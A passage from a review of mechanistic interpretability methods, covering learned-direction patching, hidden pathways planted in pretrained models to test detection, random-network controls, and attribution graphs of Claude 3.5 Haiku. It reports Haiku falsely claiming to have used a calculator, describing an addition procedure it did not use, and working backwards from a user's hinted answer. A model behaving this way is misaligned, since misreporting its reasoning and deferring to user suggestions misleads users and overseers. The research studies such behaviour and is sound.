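They showed this by applying the removal test to h₃, the unit that does carry x in the small network. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so by that standard h₃ would also be an illusion. But this result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. When the remainder is rescaled to length 1, patching along it changes the output to 5. The remainder of the misleading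 mix also gives 5 when rescaled, because both remainders lie along the output weights. The rescaled test therefore passes both directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, and point out that an intervention could halve a logit difference by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference is still large for one component, since circuits often spread a signal over several components and three effects of this size would change the answer.

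Makelov and colleagues also made the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This experiment is easier to fault because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such training may only find a direction that produces the other fact's answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name task, DAS changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases if applied to the residual stream after layer 8, and in 4% if applied inside the MLP. Both groups therefore agree on where the model stores the position of the name. They disagree about what a successful patch elsewhere would mean. Wu and colleagues would regard it as evidence of latent structure in the network. Such structure may be useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't explain the model's answer to an ordinary input if ordinary inputs never activate it.

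### When part of a state does more than the whole

The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has an odd property. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the entire residual stream at the same place reduced it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do more than the whole. For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction d is approximately

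effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two runs' states and w gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the state. The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between w and Δ:

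largest effect / whole effect = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

This is exact for the three-unit network because that network is linear. The angle there is about 72° and the ratio is about 2.1, so some direction would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, although neither input gives more than 5.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training tends to produce directions whose effects are too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this excess on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. Directions that started from the same random values but were trained to match the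 effect of the whole input came within a median of 3.0% of it, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

DAS also had a larger effect than whole-state patching deeper inside the six smallest models, at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. One task used movie reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at the verb after layer 10 moved the model's judgment 9% as far as replacing the review did, while patching only along the direction DAS learned moved it 86% as far. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when another region of the sentence was patched too. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

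A researcher who uses learned directions to locate a decision could therefore place it at a word or layer that contributes almost nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state next to every learned effect. This comparison would have cast doubt on the MLP direction in GPT-2, but the learned effect also exceeds the whole-state effect for the residual direction, which passed several other tests. The comparison measures how much of an effect the model's own state can account for, not whether the direction represents the intended variable.

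### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to pretrained models so that the mechanism would be known. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. One was to continue phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and the other was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

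Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP at the last token and stays at zero until that input passes a threshold:

activation = max(0, u · input − b)

Here u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · input on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 2.0 and b is 2.3, the unit is inactive on every benchmark prompt. A patch that raises u · input to 3.1 gives it an activation of 0.8, and the unit's output can then change the answer.

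Every altered model contained 24 of these units. In some versions, they were new units that wrote directly to the output. In others, they drove either one existing neuron or 64. The hardest version to detect spread the signal over 128 existing neurons and clipped each neuron's value to its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen ran each intervention twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. If a patch produced the other input's answer only when the pathways were on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The study covered 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, patched layer, type of pathway and random seed. The interventions ranged from copying a whole state to learning a direction with DAS.

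Learned directions often used the planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the unclipped pathways present, and the pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the verb task, which has a stronger natural signal, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training helped in GPT-2, the only model where they tried it. On the pronoun task, the share of DAS's successes that depended on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still depended on the planted pathways despite the penalty.

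### Distance from natural states and the clamping test

Liu and Chen tested whether misleading patches leave the model in a strange state by measuring how far each patched state was from the nearest natural one. They scored both this distance and their own test by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. They included only successful interventions because the aim was to distinguish those that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes.

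Distance from natural states did not reliably identify successes that used the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so these successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen think this is probably because a small, ordinary-looking push can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger push. Distance from the plane through neighbouring natural states did no better, and two more elaborate measures gave inconsistent results.

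Their own test looks at the layers after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of its values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run and clamp every neuron to its range. The score is the part of the decision that disappears:

score = (logit difference − logit difference after clamping) / typical natural logit difference

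A logit difference is positive when it favours the answer that the patched run gave, and negative scores are set to zero. If clamping reduces the difference from 3 to 0.5, a drop of 2.5, and the typical natural value is also 2.5, the score is 1.

The table below gives AUROC values. A pathway is "visible" if it pushes individual neurons outside their natural range. The last column gives the values for a variant that first replaces each layer's activity with the closest match in the space spanned by 30 similar natural runs.

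| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural state, all pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Variant, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
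| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways are weaker evidence than they seem, because clamping is almost the same operation that defines the correct label. A new unit that is inactive on every prompt has a natural range of zero, so clamping switches it off. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test. On the in-range pathways, plain clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. The variant did better in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but was close to chance on Qwen's pronoun task. No method they tried reliably detects a pathway made up of ordinary activity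 in an unusual combination.

### The same test in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, with nothing planted, and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that out-of-range activity supplies more than a typical natural logit difference. At most 0.8% of successes with any standard type of intervention scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

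They also tried to provoke the problem by making DAS avoid both the direction it would normally learn and the main direction in which the states vary. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than those they excluded.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1. All of them came from patches at the last token after layer 20, where copying the whole state produced no such cases. The model normally uses the neurons involved, but the patches drove them beyond their usual values. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because an unmodified model provides no ground truth to check them against and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

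The low rates are good evidence that standard patches in these models seldom work by forcing neurons outside their usual range, but they don't rule out other hidden pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The clamping test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss effects that depend on attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that holding attention weights fixed removed 75% of the summed DAS effect at the places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect.

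### Circuits that researchers built themselves

Planting a known pathway in a model leaves the rest of its mechanism unknown. To know the whole mechanism, researchers can write it as a program and compile the program into a transformer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the two main steps. First, a compiler called Tracr produces a transformer in which every component has a known role, but its weights do not resemble those of a trained model. Researchers therefore train new networks with the same known circuits and more natural weights, which are collected in InterpBench. The training aligns each network with the compiled circuit by swapping internal states, and it penalises contributions from components outside the circuit. The paper uses 84 of these circuits, with 163 labelled components, to test how well AI agents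 explain what each component does.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten InterpBench models to test faithfulness, the usual score for a proposed circuit. Researchers compute it by replacing the signals from the rest of the model and measuring how closely the circuit's output probabilities match those of the intact model. Geng and colleagues swapped some components of the known circuits for others, keeping the size the same. They then compared circuits in pairs to see whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts.

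The score often ranked a worse circuit above a better one, especially when zeros replaced the missing signals. In one InterpBench model, it ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those edited circuits matched the model's answers 61.29 percentage points less often, on average, than the known circuit did. Replacing the missing signals with signals from other prompts worked much better. The score then ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs. When it wrongly ranked an edited circuit above the known one, the average loss was at most 0.34 points in any InterpBench model. This supports the earlier advice to patch with states from real alternative inputs.

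The problem also affects automatic searches for circuits. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits that four search methods had found for four tasks in pretrained models. Even when the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

They argue that replacing the outside signals changes what the circuit's own components receive, so circuits that work well despite the replacements score higher. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent errors. They selected those cases, so the result doesn't show what share of all errors has this cause, but it does show that the replacements contributed to many of them.

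A researcher could use the same approach for Jane's apples by compiling one network that recomputes the sum and another that only compares the printed results. A tracing method that can't distinguish these networks would not reliably show how a language model does its checks.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is a control that is easier to set up. It has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method reports in it must be spurious. Several methods have failed this test. As described earlier, flexible alignment maps fitted a naming algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models. DAS has a similar problem even though its maps are linear. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, found that DAS produces effects throughout a model's training, starting with the newly initialised network.

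Probes can fail too, as *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found with a transformer that designs molecules. The study trained the same probes on the states of the trained network and of an untrained copy, using 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and no property scored more than 0.036 lower on the untrained network. Training had enabled the network to design useful molecules, but the probe scores barely reflected this because even random weights preserve much of the information in the input, and a probe can extract it.

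Random controls also do well on tests of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's states into features people can try to label. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which features from untrained transformers scored nearly as high on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained ones. Other controls keep the trained transformer but replace part of the autoencoder with noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that these controls score 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for real autoencoders, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a probe may use only one feature. They do much worse than real autoencoders at controlling GPT-2's name-copying circuit through edits to a few features. Controlling a known circuit is therefore better evidence of learned features than a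 convincing label is.

For Jane's problem, a probe that predicts whether a sum is false should at least do better on a trained model than on an untrained copy. But if the model learned to compare the printed numbers during training, a probe that detects only a mismatch between them could also pass this test.

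## Attribution graphs of single answers

Most of the methods so far need a researcher to guess what to look for. A probe needs a label, a patch needs a second input, and causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm. An attribution graph needs only a prompt and the model's answer, and it maps intermediate steps that may have led from one to the other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, which was developed at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

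### A substitute with readable parts

Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a state, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It does this through features, only a few of which are active at any token. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

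features at layer k: a_k = JumpReLU(W_k · x_k)

estimated MLP output at layer ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Here x_k is the residual stream, the W and D matrices are learned, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the estimates and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens it promotes.

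Running a model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs is a demanding test because errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a fairly hard set of prompts, where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used different transcoders and prompts and reports a match on 98.7% of tokens in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

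To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the substitute model so that it reproduces every state and output of the original on that prompt. They fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run, and add an error term wherever the features miss part of an MLP's output. Because these changes guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the features describe the computation correctly.

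### Edges, influence and pruning

With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Each edge is a direct effect:

edge from s to t = activation of s · weight from s to t

The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

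In an example with invented numbers, a prompt mentions Dallas and the model answers "Austin".

| Receiving node | From the token "Dallas" | From a "Texas" feature | From error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3.0 | | 1.0 |
| Output "Austin" | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

To include indirect effects, the method converts each node's inputs into shares, ignoring their signs, and multiplies the shares along each path. "Dallas" supplies 75% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", so the path through "Texas" carries 37.5% of the influence on the answer. The direct edge from "Dallas" carries another 37.5%, and the remaining 25% starts at error terms. The replacement score is the share that can be traced back to input tokens, here 0.75. The completeness score is more lenient: a node counts toward it if most of its immediate inputs come from features or tokens, even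 if an error term enters further back.

A graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. They can usually remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. In one example, the default pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles, such as those related to Texas.

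### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't show that the substitute works like the original, just as verdicts alone couldn't distinguish total-first from match-first.

Ameisen and colleagues accept the point and treat each graph as a source of hypotheses. To test one, they change the activations of a group of features in the original model, often to the negative of their normal values. They write the changed contribution into the MLP outputs over a range of layers, then check whether later features and the answer change as expected from the graph.

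Across many pairs of features, the graph's score for how strongly one feature influences a later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the later feature changed when the earlier one was removed. When the researchers made the same changes in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for direct links than for long chains of links.

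The tests are also easier to pass than they look. The method blocks knock-on effects within the chosen range of layers, which guarantees some of the predicted effects there, and the researchers usually choose the range that gives the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, which avoid the first problem.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both in the attribution graph for this answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also had direct edges to "Austin".

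Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

To replace the intermediate step, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The model produced the name of the capital from the California features alone, whereas a swap at a late layer would have replaced its whole internal state there. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activation.

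The swap is good evidence that the answer depends on a step that identifies the US state, but it doesn't measure how much the direct link from Dallas to Austin contributes on the ordinary prompt. A model can evidently use a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time, so finding one in a graph doesn't rule out the other.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" has parallel pathways. One uses features for numbers of roughly the right size to estimate the result, and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit. In this pathway, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5, and the pathways together give 95.

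Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a feature for the particular pair of digits. A feature that reads two numbers directly receives a contribution from each, and adds them. Its inputs for four sums must therefore satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too, and the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate stage that recognises particular combinations. The same applies to a model that works out 5 + 8 before judging Jane's solution.

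Interventions mostly confirmed the separate pathways. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active on texts with no written sum. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959, so the publication year was 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is better evidence of calculation than a correct answer to 36 + 59, which a model could have memorised.

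When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no such procedure in the graph, and the graph for the longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as the earlier one. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately.

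The graph is less reliable as evidence of how the model stores the numbers. In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors note that other studies found numbers arranged along a helix and added through trigonometric operations. Transcoders can split such a shape into many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs. The features for pairs of digits may therefore be partly a product of the transcoder, even though changing them affects the answer as expected.

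### A calculation worked backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three answers in which Haiku wrote out its working. In the first, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step.

In the second, it needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was guessing. But the graph is incomplete, so they couldn't rule out a computation that their features didn't capture, such as a bias towards digits that are common in cosines.

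The third problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 to find an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model's value for the cosine away from 0.8.

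The researchers also changed the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku's working consistently ended at whatever the user had suggested. On the square root problem, Haiku always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test shows, without access to the model's internals, that the cosine answer depends on the hint. The graph shows how the hint enters the calculation.

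Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about these prompts before they made the graphs, so the examples don't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar case. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the hint.

### The same question in other words

An attribution graph shows, for example, how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To generalise from one graph, researchers need to know whether rewording the prompt or changing a value produces the same graph.

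The Oakland prompt gave a graph like the Dallas one, with California and Sacramento in the corresponding places. Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in groups that seemed to be shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. So a feature can drop out of a graph because it became less influential, even though it is still active.

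The researchers tested the mechanism shared across languages by replacing Haiku's features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a suitable synonym in each language. But the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English prompt, and the edit began to work only at about four times, so it may have relied on a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

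The researcher's choices can also produce different graphs of the same prompt. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned one raw graph in three ways and got 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, which kept 78%, 88% and 93% of the influence on the answer. The three graphs had 625 edges in common, called the consensus. The consensus has the same size and share of influence as the smallest graph, so in this run comparing the three graphs added nothing to using the strictest pruning alone. It did keep more influence than 625 edges chosen by influence alone, which kept 73%. Across 20 prompts, restoring the model's states at the consensus positions also recovered more of the answer than restoring them at comparable positions elsewhere. The consensus edges seem to matter, but agreement between pruning settings doesn't establish that the same edges would appear if the prompt were paraphrased.

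Researchers studying circuits of attention heads and MLPs have varied the prompts more systematically. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name-completion task, using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on wording.

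One head in GPT-2 copies the correct name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the prompt, but it uses different signals in each case. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the head responds to more general signs of parallel structure. So the same component can give the right answer for different reasons on two variants of a prompt. The descriptions of these signals are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of interpretability.

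Differences between circuits don't always matter. The interchangeable circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* came from a task in which a model copies a word from an earlier sequence. The study varied only how common the words were. The 75 circuits from five models differed between common and rare words, and also between repeated extractions with equally common words. Yet in the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

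The same procedure did find a real difference in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, so it can detect at least some such differences. The paper leaves open whether graphs made of features have the same problem. Until someone tests this, a difference between two attribution graphs is a reason to try the features from one prompt on the other, rather than proof that the mechanisms differ.

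### How much of a graph changes

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, measured how many features differ between two graphs of the same prompt when one fact in the model changes. They compared graphs from Gemma-2-2B before and after 500 such edits, for example one that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. On average, 94.4% of the features in the new graph had been inactive at the same position before the edit.

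To find the changes that mattered, the researchers used control prompts about related facts that the edit should not affect. They kept only the features whose activation change was larger than 99% of the changes on those prompts, which left 14.0%. For features that disappeared, the share fell from 27.2% to 3.2%.

Some of the change comes from the transcoder, which Friedman and Song had not retrained for the edited model. The replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on the control prompts. Even so, activating the top 5% of the new features together in the unedited model raised the new answer's score by 8.16, compared with 4.94 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. Choosing by influence worked better for suppressing the old answer.

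### Replications on open models

Several groups have rebuilt the method. According to Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released a public library for it, EleutherAI independently released another, and Goodfire used its own version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. The groups reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. They studied smaller models than Haiku and often found simpler mechanisms.

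Scores from open models are similar to Anthropic's or better. Ameisen and colleagues give an example graph with a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved how a transcoder divides its active features among layers, and reached 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts. The scores depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active features, so comparing them doesn't show which method is best.

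The scores also don't measure how well the substitute copies the model's answers. In one experiment in the joint review, extra training brought the substitute's output probabilities closer to GPT-2's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Haiku cases therefore show that a model can reason in these ways, but not how often it does.

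The work also depends heavily on human judgment. A trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this labour by grouping features automatically. When *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also reads images, human experts still worked out the final circuits.

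Labels can be wrong even for simple features. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at example texts, they thought the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They could correct this because they had plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In Jane's problem, a researcher could similarly label a feature "wrong sum" when it responds only to a mismatch between the printed numbers.

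Features can also be too narrow to give a consistent account of the computation across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Error terms sometimes hide the whole computation. In one case, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Transcoders are trained on ordinary text and are likely to do worst on unusual inputs, which may include some of the flawed inputs that a study of checking would use.

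A graph normally includes only active features, which is a problem when the absence of a signal matters. Suppose a model answers "valid" unless a feature that detects mistakes becomes active. The graph for that answer won't contain the feature, so a researcher would have to find it in the graph of a rejected solution and then look for what kept it inactive in the accepted one.

For a study of checking, the most serious gap in these graphs is that they don't explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at that option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that selection happened through attention, which the method takes as given. The researchers found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless". In Jane's problem, an attention head might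 compare the printed sum with the model's own by attending to a number only when the two differ. The graph would show information moving from that number to the verdict, but not the comparison that caused it to move.

Franco and colleagues address this gap with a method that traces why each head attends where it does and needs no substitute model. They applied it to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. At the last word, an MLP in layer 17 writes a signal that causes a head in layer 18 to attend to geographic associations at "Dallas", and the head then copies "Austin" to the end of the prompt. They describe no separate step for Texas. Gemma may reach the answer differently from Haiku, but the method could also miss a step inside an MLP, because it doesn't trace what caused the MLP's output.

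## How models detect errors in arithmetic and in their own answers

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can miss a check that a model carries out by attending from one number to another. Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose study supplied the problem about Jane's apples, examined the attention heads themselves. They found heads that compare the two printed numbers, but little evidence that the models use their own sum to judge a solution.

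### Four small models and two kinds of mistake

The study tested Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), and both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its math version. Each prompt gives a word problem and a worked solution and ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model must judge the solution without first writing any reasoning. Eight templates vary the wording. Every problem adds two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit sum, and every wrong number in a solution is also between 10 and 19.

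The researchers scored the models on pairs of solutions, one correct and one with a mistake. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both solutions correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that always answered "valid" would score 0%.

| Model | Only the printed sum is wrong | Both numbers are wrong and match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
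| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

When only the final answer was wrong, each model scored within 1.5 points of its result in the first column. All four models gave the right sum every time they completed the equation themselves, so weak arithmetic can't explain the second column. The math version of Qwen was nearly perfect when the two numbers disagreed but the worst of the four when they matched.

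### Heads that compare the printed numbers

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the components behind these verdicts by scoring every connection between components at each token position. They used attribution patching, which approximates activation patching with gradients. For each template, they kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that reproduced the full model's average logit difference to within 1%. These sets contained between 100 and 900 connections.

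They then looked for connections that recurred across templates. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they found 245 for a wrong sum and 53 for a wrong final answer, with 49 in common. Those 49 alone recovered about 80% of the logit difference for either mistake. A model that compares the two numbers would show this overlap, because a mismatch doesn't reveal which number is wrong.

Most of the important connections are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. The researchers call several attention heads there consistency heads. One head in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B links each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the printed sum. The first digits are always 1, and the head attends strongly between them in every solution. It attends strongly between the second digits only when they match, whether the numbers are both right or both wrong. Other heads attend strongly to numbers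 that differ.

To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with matching errors, such as the one with 16 twice. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the printed sum is wrong. The model then detected many more of the errors, although the printed numbers still matched. Replacing the patterns of two to six heads had a similar effect in the other three models.

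The researchers multiplied the copied attention patterns by between 3.1 and 3.4. A head's attention weights at any position normally add up to 1, so no ordinary input could produce the patched pattern. The experiment shows that the heads can change the verdict, but it may overstate how much they contribute in an ordinary run. The patch may also work partly through an unnatural route like those in the networks with planted pathways.

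### The comparison comes before the sum

The model seems to compute its own sum too late for this comparison. The six consistency heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. To find where the models do the arithmetic, Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the text off at "5 + 8 =", paired it with a different sum such as "3 + 9 =", and traced a second circuit. In all four models, this circuit was mainly in the higher layers.

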